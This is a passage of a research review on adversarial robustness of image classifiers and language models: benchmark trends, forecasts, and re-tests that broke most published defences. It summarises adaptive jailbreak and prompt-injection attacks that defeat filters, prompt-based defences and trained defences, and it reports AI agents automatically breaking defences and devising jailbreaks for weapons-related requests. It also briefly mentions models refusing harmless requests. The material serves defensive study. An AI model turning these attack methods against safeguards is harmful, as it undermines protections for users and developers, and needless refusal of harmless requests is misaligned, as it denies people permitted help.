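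CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. Much of what ordinary classifiers rely on is therefore faint enough for an attacker to overwrite.

When networks were trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy, while additional computation alone helped much less. The experiment limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, so its accuracy levels are not comparable with the leaderboard's, but the pattern fits the record-holders' growing dependence on extra images. If every doubling adds a fixed number of points, steady progress requires exponentially growing data. Of the theoretical explanations for the slowdown,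 the need for more data has the most evidence.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

More data would not help if robustness and accuracy were incompatible. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where they are. One input matches the label 95% of the time and is too strong for the attacker to change. Many other inputs are each very weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse all of these weak correlations by shifting each input slightly.

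If a classifier's ordinary error is δ, its robust accuracy can be at most 19δ in this task. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong input gets 95% on both measures. Unlimited data would not change these figures.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool, which seemed to confirm the conflict. But the proof depends on classes overlapping once the attacker has altered the images, and the distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that this is rare in standard image collections. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, though their evidence covers only the images in those collections. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated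 part of the objection. They wrote that even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may owe their high scores to faint cues that robust training stops them from using.

On the leaderboard, the record-holders' clean and robust accuracy rose together from 2017 to 2024. *Generalist++* (2025) reports small gains on ImageNet in both clean accuracy (1.46 points) and robust accuracy (0.92 points) over standard adversarial training of the same network. A fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy would have lowered one as the other rose, so it is a poor explanation for the slowdown.

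### The number of parameters

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke argued that networks might be too small to be robust. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. They proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d inputs each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). A model with n parameters can fit the data but may be √d times steeper than a smooth fit, which takes about n × d parameters.

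A simple construction shows where n × d comes from. It places a smooth bump around each of the n training examples, with a height equal to the example's label. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its height, so the model needs n × (d + 1) parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, that is about 47 million parameters, compared with 60,000 for a fit that need not be smooth.

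The theorem has several conditions:

- The data must satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data.
- The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than the noise would justify.
- The weights must not be enormous.

A model may not meet the second condition if its training stops early. The first condition may matter even more, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that about n parameters may be enough for general data. But the original theorem's focus on squared error is no longer much of a restriction, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends such laws to the losses common in classification.

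In a discussion they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke applied their law to ImageNet and estimated that a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The result depends on the images' effective number of dimensions, which is smaller than the number of pixels because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Bubeck and Sellke assumed a couple of thousand dimensions but also cited an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size some networks had already reached.

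CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 3,072 inputs each, need at most 154 million parameters. The WideResNet-70-16 that set the record in October 2020 had 267 million, and progress slowed after that. Fitting hundreds of millions of generated images closely could require more parameters, so model size may start to matter again as data grows. But Prach and Lampert found that their networks could fit all of CIFAR-10's training images robustly, and concluded that capacity was not the current bottleneck.

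### Less effort or a worn-out benchmark

A rival explanation is that the best researchers left for language models. This fits the lack of new leaderboard entries after 2024 but fits the earlier slowdown badly, because the pace fell after October 2020 and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. People may have worked less on the problem during the slow years, but those who stayed used more computation for each record and far more for each point gained.

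The complaint about the benchmark is stronger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noted that researchers had applied adversarial training mainly to small problems. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues wrote that the field still centred on small networks and tiny images, while the rest of machine learning had moved to web-scale data. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, and changing each pixel by up to 8/255 can make some of them unrecognisable. If the small images and limited data caused the plateau, training on far more images at a larger size should restart progress.

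### Robust training on web data

Scaling up adversarial training improved robustness on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images from the web. To reduce the compute needed, they trained on 5.12 billion samples at only 84 by 84 pixels, then on about 45 million at higher resolutions. The resulting model, AdvXL, has 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy beat the previous record by 11.4 points, after a year in which the leaderboard's best ImageNet score had barely moved. The leaderboard doesn't include AdvXL, so it understates progress on larger images.

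AdvXL still misclassifies 29% of attacked images. It misclassifies 16.1% even without an attack, which accounts for more than half of those errors, and the attack adds the other 12.9 points.

The method also works for models that connect images with text. Many vision-language models read images using part of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Earlier attempts to make CLIP robust briefly retrained a finished model on ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a version, ΔCLIP, adversarially on web data. Under attack with a budget of 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier version. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the 76.6% of an ordinary CLIP. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the ones it beat, so not all of the gain comes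 from the data. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, its robust accuracy was only 21.6%.

Scale improves robustness much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks made visible changes to the images, such as adding coloured masks, without access to the model. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of about 13. These trends partly overlap because larger models also tended to have more training data. Across the full range of dataset sizes, an increase of about 18,000 times, the fitted attack success rate fell from about 36% to 23%.

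Generated images have not helped on ImageNet as much as real ones from the web. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use generated images on ImageNet brought limited gains, and that the training loss tended to oscillate and lead to overfitting. This again suggests that a shortage of good data held back progress on the benchmarks more than a lack of interest did, and that the jump on ImageNet will be hard to repeat. AdvXL's collection was roughly a thousand times the size of ImageNet, and another thousandfold increase would require about a trillion images.

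Adversarial training can add five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training, and developers may not be able to avoid this extra computation by adding robustness only at the end. Training a complete vision-language model on attacked images while teaching it to follow instructions made it more robust when it was built on ΔCLIP, an adversarially trained version of CLIP. The same training collapsed when the model was built on an ordinary CLIP.

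## How well forecasters predicted robustness

In August 2021, when gains on CIFAR-10 were already slowing, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prize money for forecasts of four AI benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This appears to be the only public contest to have checked forecasts of adversarial robustness against results.

### The 2021 contest

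The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best result any AI system would achieve on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The other three benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (video recognition). Participants gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check their central estimates and their 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the result.

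The results for June 2022 were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | yes |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | yes |

Of the four benchmarks, only robust accuracy fell short of the forecast. The error was small compared with the errors on the two language benchmarks, and the forecasters had considered a result that low unlikely but possible.

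The forecasters had little reason to work hard on their answers, because each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) also recalled that the forecasting software had limited how wide a distribution could be. So the published intervals were probably narrower than the forecasters' real uncertainty, which makes the robustness miss look even less remarkable.

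In 2023 Steinhardt scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, where the best results had reached 69.6% and 86.4%. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best MATH result would be 21% by then and 52% by June 2025, but the actual result was already close to 52% in 2022. They entered new predictions in the summer of 2022 and did better on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt ranked them last of the five forecasts he compared, behind the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, himself, and the AI experts and generalist forecasters in another tournament. Their error on robustness may therefore be due as much to this particular group of forecasters as to the difficulty of predicting robustness.

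### What the forecasters seem to have extrapolated

Participants competed for a fixed pool of money, which discouraged them from sharing their reasoning. Few published any, so what they extrapolated has to be inferred from their forecasts.

The 66.6% result was Rebuffi's record, set in March 2021, before the contest opened. The crowd expected a gain of 3.8 points by the following June, but there was none. The next table compares the CIFAR-10 leaderboard record at all four contest dates with three simple projections from Rebuffi's record that a forecaster could have made in August 2021. The first adds 6.0 points a year, the average since June 2017. The second adds 3.8 points a year, the average since Carmon's record of May 2019. The third assumes the error keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year as it had since 2017.

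| Date | Actual record | Average gain since 2017 | Average gain since 2019 | Steady proportional fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 66.6% | 74.1% | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| June 2023 | 70.7% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| June 2024 | 73.7% | 86.1% | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| June 2025 | 73.7% | 92.1% | 82.9% | 81.3% |

The crowd forecast 70.4% for June 2022, well below the first projection and about a point below the other two. The forecasters seem to have expected slower progress than the straight line from 2017 implied, at roughly the pace of the previous two years, but actual progress was slower than they expected.

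All three projections were too high on every date. A forecaster who assumed no progress after March 2021 would have missed by 4.6 points on average, compared with 5.6 for the best of the three. The no-progress forecast is still more accurate, by a smaller margin, if the June 2025 figure includes the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported outside the leaderboard.

The projections failed partly because the record rises in steps. Wang's classifier passed the crowd's figure for June 2022 in February 2023, about seven months late. A forecaster who estimates the average pace correctly can still miss badly on a fixed date if the next step comes after that date.

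The averages were also too high because the earlier gains had relied heavily on real photographs, which were scarce. Wang's gain relied on generated images, so its timing depended on progress in image generation, a different field. In his forecasts for MATH, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points each might add. A similar list for robustness would have shown in 2021 that the next large gain probably needed a new supply of images. The list would not have given a date for that gain, but it would have been a reason to forecast slower progress than the trend.

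### Whether safety lags behind capability

Steinhardt found the 2022 result somewhat worrying because he thought it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. If that is a general pattern, a forecaster should expect agents to become useful well before they become hard to hijack. The contest is weak evidence for such a pattern, because small changes would have reversed the result.

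The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model whose results Google published on the day the forecasts came due. According to Steinhardt, the previous best was about 7%. If the contest had ended one day earlier, the MATH result would also have fallen short of its forecast, by a larger margin than the robustness result did.

The robustness result depended on a correction to the score of one published defence, a neural ODE classifier. Its original score, from October 2021, would have put the result 0.9 points above the forecast. Without the second attack that exposed the error, forecasters might have appeared slightly too pessimistic about robustness.

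The contest's timing also mattered because it opened less than a year after the large jump of October 2020, and a period of little progress after such a jump is unsurprising.

The type of task could also explain the pattern. Both large surprises were on language benchmarks, while the image benchmark and the video benchmark each came within four points of the forecast. Because only one of the contest's four benchmarks measured robustness, its results cannot distinguish slow progress in safety from fast progress in language models. Scores on capability benchmarks sometimes fall short of forecasts too. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse a survey of 421 forecasters. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, was 88%. The result was 80.9%, a shortfall nearly twice as large as the one on robust CIFAR-10.

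The rates of progress support Steinhardt better than the forecasting errors do. Between August 2021 and June 2023, the error rate fell from 93.1% to 30.4% on MATH and from about 50% to 13.6% on MMLU, but only from 33.4% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 under attack. Even if the highest achievable accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images is 90%, the gap between actual accuracy and that limit shrank by less than a fifth.

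There is also some evidence that language models can become more capable without becoming more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compared several model families under several attacks and found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. Developers can still improve robustness by training for it at scale, as AdvXL demonstrated on ImageNet. The lag on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect how much more money and computation went into language models.

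### Other forecasts of AI progress

Other scored forecasts mostly erred in the opposite direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The tournament had no category for robustness. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Some were specialists and others were generalists with good track records, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

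The survey that Epoch AI analysed included two benchmarks that matter for agents. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score was 24.5% when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Forecasters underestimated how well agents would operate a computer and how well models would do some of an attacker's work. None of the questions in the published results concerned robustness or prompt injection.

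Raising every AI forecast in the 2021 contest would have improved the forecasts for MATH and MMLU but worsened the one for robustness.

### Open questions on robustness and prompt injection

The longest-running forecast is Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, which has been open since March 2019 and is due to close at the end of 2030. "Unrestricted" probably comes from Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, which invited researchers to build classifiers that make no confident mistakes even when an attacker can submit any input. This is much harder than resisting changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

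When 77 people had answered on Metaculus, their median date was August 2026. They gave a 50% chance to dates between July 2024 and July 2029, and a 16.7% chance to dates after 2030. By October 2025, with 79 forecasters, the estimate was 6 October 2026, which has now passed. That estimate looks much too optimistic, because the best classifier on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still gets about a quarter of the images wrong, even under a far stricter limit on the attacker. Forecasters have also had little reason to update it, since the question may stay open for four more years.

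Forecasts for language models are more recent and rest on less evidence. Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, including one on prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. He asked for 90% confidence intervals on numerical questions. Carlini (2025) noted in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* that it was still too early to grade the answers.

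His question on attacks also became a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, is about leading models that anyone can download. A model counts if it has been out for a while, no research paper shows how to break it, and people generally agree that breaking it is hard. It need not be perfect; the criteria give Linux and the Chrome browser as examples of software that is secure enough. In September 2025 traders put the chance of such a model at 22% by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. Only seven people had traded, so these figures reflect little more than a few personal opinions.

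An earlier Manifold market drew more interest. In 2024 Davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cited a new defence and predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year. The market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), would resolve to "yes" if three experts of similar standing said publicly that this had happened. In December 2024, after 95 people had traded, the price implied a 4% chance. The test was subjective because the market's creator would choose which experts counted, and he had also bet on success.

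Commenters on that market discussed whether image classifiers are a good guide to language models at all. One thought that language models were proving much easier to make robust. Someone also pointed out that three models using the new type of defence had survived an ongoing jailbreaking contest with about 500 registered participants, and got the reply that related models also refused harmless requests, including one for instructions on growing roses. A model can look robust because it refuses too much, so a forecast of when attacks will stop working also needs to specify how useful the model must remain.

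In the *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, eleven researchers who study prompt injection, including Carlini, predicted that a coding agent would follow planted instructions and deploy software with a known vulnerability. Eleven supported another prediction, that an attacker would use an agent to steal sensitive data, for instance through an assistant that reads and writes email.

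## How often published defences have been broken, and how soon

Forecasts of robustness start from published results and inherit any errors in them. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers re-tested 44 published defences in four large studies and broke 42 of them, fully or partly. A defence counts as broken here if an attack pushed its performance well below what its developers reported, while staying within the limits they had set for the attacker.

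### Image defences from 2017 to 2024

By 2017 nobody had a reliable way to classify attacked images correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject, all published within the previous year. A stronger general-purpose attack, made without knowledge of the detectors, showed that six were much weaker than their developers believed, and attacks built for each detector defeated all ten.

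One of the detectors looked for unusual signals inside the network and caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attack designed for this detector got past it completely, with changes that were 34% larger than on an unprotected network but still invisible to people. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the borders of the digit images are almost always black, while attacked images had faint marks there. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, it found no difference between attacked and ordinary images.

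In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker could not use, and the group broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that held were Madry's adversarial training, at 47% robust accuracy, and a variant of it whose developers had claimed only 16% at about half the usual perturbation size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the attack paper appeared at a conference three months after ICLR, but the preprint was out in February 2018, before ICLR took place.

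Developers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each based on a different idea, and broke them all. They contacted the developers before publishing, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

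In August 2024, Ensemble Everything Everywhere raised hopes again by reporting 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the leaderboard record of 73.71%. The defence gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the answers from several of the network's layers. It withstood AutoAttack, and the changes that attacks made to images resembled the target object, which is often a sign of real robustness.

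In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced the released version's robust accuracy from 62% under AutoAttack to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it fell from 48% to 14%. They used only 100 test images, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but the drops are far larger than that. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found a programming error in an early version of the re-test that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version.

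The next table compares developers' figures for eleven image defences with the results of re-testing. Datasets and budgets differ between rows, but each row uses the defence's own threat model or a standard setting that its developers also tested.

| Defence | Re-tested | Robust accuracy reported | After re-testing | Adversarially trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns pixel values into strings of 0s and 1s) | 2018 | 80% | 30% | yes |
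| Input transformations (compress or rebuild the image) | 2018 | over 60% | 0% | no |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more typical one) | 2018 | 46% | 9% | no |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 33% | 0% | no |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the strongest signals) | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% | yes |
| Error-correcting codes (combines many yes-or-no classifiers) | 2020 | 57% | under 5% | no |
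| Ensemble diversity (trains several networks to disagree) | 2020 | 48% | 0% | no |
| Mixup inference (blends the image with others) | 2020 | 57% | 44% | yes |
| ME-Net (deletes pixels and reconstructs them) | 2020 | 50% | 32% | yes |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per category) | 2020 | 55% | 37% | yes |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 2024 | 62% | 11% | no |

The median loss is 48 points. The defences without adversarial training all ended at 11% or less. Four of the five that included it kept between 30% and 44%, probably mostly because of the adversarial training. For example, the network used in Mixup inference scored 42.5% without the defence and 43.9% with it. Some of the additions lowered the score. Tramèr and colleagues note that the type of network used in ME-Net scores more than 40% with adversarial training alone, compared with 32% when ME-Net is added.

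### Defences of language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise in October 2025 with twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks tuned to each defence and plenty of computing power, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. The defences were of four kinds:

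- Some add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. A static test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, gave success rates as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- Others train the model on known attacks. For MetaSecAlign, the success rate on the same tasks went from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time.
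- Filters inspect text before or after the model processes it. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- The last kind relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as before. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge.

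These rates are for a well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation, and when they attacked the filters, they could see each filter's confidence, which an outsider often can't. They were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, so their rates are a poor guide to what an attack would cost a criminal. However, they also held a contest in which more than 500 participants had only limited feedback from the systems. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

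### Why the original tests were wrong

An attack is a search for a harmful input. The search can fail because no such input exists or because the search got stuck. Developers whose defences were later broken had usually assumed that no such input existed, but their defences had made the test attack fail without removing the weakness.

Most of the 2018 defences hindered attacks by making the gradient unreliable. Some rounded the image or changed it at random, and others put it through so many calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Attackers broke these defences once they could better estimate which direction to search.

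The developers' own figures sometimes gave reason to doubt their results. Thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 67% against attack images computed on a different network, a sign that the white-box attack was faulty. The defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when each pixel could move by half of the full brightness range. An attacker can use changes that large to turn every picture into the same grey square, so a classifier with ten categories would be right only about 10% of the time.

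By 2020 the mistakes were more often in how developers designed or ran their tests. Many reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The main attacks used to test ensemble diversity ran for only ten steps. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence, presented at a leading security conference, that was tested with an attack that made the classifier more accurate. He changed one character in the code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

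Many developers test language models with static tests, which do not search for successful attacks at all, and Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade ago. Failed attacks are also much harder to interpret for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by replacing the picture, so a failure under those conditions means the test is faulty. Language model tests lack this check because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out, even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual work.

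### How long defences survived

The table below shows the number of months between the first public version of each defence and the first public version of the study that broke it. All figures are approximate.

| Re-test | How the defences were chosen | Tested | Broken | Median months to break | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | the first seven papers on detection | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1–9 |
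| February 2018 | all unproved white-box defences at one conference | 9 | 7 | 3 | about 3 |
| February 2020 | one for each idea, from three conferences | 13 | 13 | 9 | 2–24 |
| November 2024 | one promising defence | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| October 2025 | a range of language-model defences | 12 | 12 | about 12 | 3–21 |
| All | | 45 | 43 | 5 | 1–24 |

Only the year of release is available for three of the language-model defences, so the 2025 median could be anywhere from 10 to 14 months. The overall median is 5 months regardless. Ensemble Everything Everywhere lasted six months if its survival is measured to the corrected re-test of February 2025.

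These times mostly measure how long it was before someone tried to attack a defence. Carlini said in his talk that he can find out within two days whether an image defence works. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attackers collect eight, nine, ten or thirteen and publish them together. The medians for 2020 and 2025 are longer because those two studies included older defences, so the longer times are weak evidence that defences had become stronger.

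The share broken, 43 of 45, is probably too high for published defences as a whole, because attackers may choose targets they expect to break. The first two studies are less prone to this bias because each included every defence that met a fixed rule. Together they broke 17 of 19, or 89%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 99%, and it should be wider because several of the defences came from the same papers or had the same flaw.

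The 2020 study is more exposed to selection bias. Tramèr and colleagues report every defence they initially selected, so they did not hide failures, but they chose at least one because it relied on what they considered a common misconception. If only 80% of defences were breakable and they had picked at random, they would have broken all thirteen about one time in eighteen. Breaking all thirteen therefore suggests either that the true rate is very high or that they had some skill at recognising weak defences, in which case the result tells us little about the defences they passed over. Their foresight was limited, though, since they had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to hold, and its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

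Most published defences have never faced an independent attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched the past decade's papers and found 211 clearly different defences with public code. They also count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has broken. The share broken would be only about 14% if all the others were sound, but nobody has checked most of them. Many would be hard to check, and a defence can remain unbroken because its code no longer works. The group could get only 46 of the 211 papers' code to run after a few hours' work on each.

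The bias affects the survival times too. The five-month median covers only defences that were broken, and attackers who try and fail may never publish. A reasonable starting estimate is that a new defence has about a 90% chance of failing under a serious attack if it has no proof of robustness and its robustness does not come from adversarial training. It is much harder to predict when that attack will come.

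### What has lasted

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have survived: adversarial training, certificates, and randomized smoothing. Smoothing takes a network's most common prediction across many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Since smoothing is a way of obtaining certificates, the three approaches are in effect two families.

Adversarial training and certification both deal with the worst case directly. Certification doesn't depend on a search for attacks. Adversarial training works only if the developer's search for the most harmful changes succeeds, so attackers can also test a well-trained network properly. When an added component disrupts this search, the network trains on weak attacks and ends up less robust, as happened with thermometer encoding and ME-Net.

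Training on attacks is not enough by itself. MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ (another of the twelve language-model defences) all trained on adversarial inputs, mostly prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early attempts with image models, which also failed against new attacks. Only training that creates fresh attacks as the model changes has produced lasting robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it includes.

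The defences that held up also claimed lower accuracy under attack. Madry's network scored 47% in the 2018 re-test, while developers were reporting up to 80% for defences that were later broken. After many more attacks, the leaderboard score for Madry's network is 44.04%, a loss of about three points, compared with a median loss of 48 points for the broken defences.

### Whether breaking defences is getting cheaper

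Breaking defences for image classifiers has become less dependent on new techniques. The 2018 study required them, but Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 and Zhang and colleagues in 2024 used only tools that were already well known. The work still took a lot of expert time, because each defence needed its own analysis.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can replace the expert. An agent receives a paper describing a defence along with its code, and has to produce images that fool it. The benchmark has 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The simplified set contains real ideas, rewritten to be easy to analyse. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave higher figures in the version published that July:

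| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real ones. Success on simplified defences is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent attacks real code. Some of the defences already had published breaks, which the models could have seen in training. Seeing them probably didn't help much, because giving an early agent the attack paper hardly improved its results.

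The agents' 37% success rate also helps in judging the selection bias, because the group chose these defences for variety and working code, without regard to how weak they looked. Human experts would presumably have broken more. However, a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because the group sometimes used simplified versions or settings that were not ideal. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates probably understate what agents can do now.

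By 2026, AI agents were improving the attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, develop new attack methods for language models with public weights. They tested the methods on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model for screening content, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The March preprint gives a success rate of up to 80% for the new methods and at most 50% for more than thirty existing ones. The later conference abstract gives up to 40% and at most 10%. In both versions, the best new method leads the best existing one by at least 30 percentage points.

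These results weaken Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but automation does not always help. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced an automated attacker that adapts its prompt injections to an agent's defences without seeing inside the system. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, tested this attacker on AgentDojo tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it succeeded only slightly more often than the original static attacks. The paper therefore left this setting out of its main adaptive tests, but it cautions that the finding applies only to that combination of attack and model. Developers may mistake a weak automated attacker's failure for robustness, just as they may with a static test.

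Panfilov and colleagues want automated attack research to become the minimum test for any new defence. If developers adopt it, more weak defences will fail before publication, and the break rates since 2017 will overstate the risk that a newly published defence will be broken. This prediction may not hold, because nearly all developers had adopted adaptive testing by 2020 and attacks still broke their defences.

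## What has been proved: the trend in certified accuracy

If the certificates are valid, no future attack can lower certified accuracy, but it is much lower than robust accuracy. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the highest published certified accuracy appears to be 41.78%, slightly below the robust accuracy of Madry's 2017 network.

Researchers have two main ways to prove robustness. Bound propagation calculates a limit on how much an attacker's changes to an image can alter a network's output, and randomized smoothing takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image.

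### Bound propagation

The simplest version replaces each input number with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For example, a network might have two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs, and the second subtracts the second input from the first. Both replace a negative result with zero. The output is the first neuron minus the second, and it represents the correct label's score minus the rival label's, so the classifier is right when the output is above zero.

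Suppose the inputs are 0.6 and 0.2, and the attacker can change each by 0.05:

1. The inputs lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. The first neuron lies between 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70 and 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90.
3. The second lies between 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 and 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.
4. The lead is at least 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so no allowed change can alter the label.

With a budget of 0.15, the same steps show only that the lead is at least −0.20, which doesn't rule out a successful attack. Yet every attack would fail, because the lead in this network is always twice the second input and so can't fall below 0.10. The method's bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, which requires a first input of 0.45, with the second neuron's highest value, which requires a first input of 0.75, and no single image has both. In a deep network, such errors build up from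 layer to layer.

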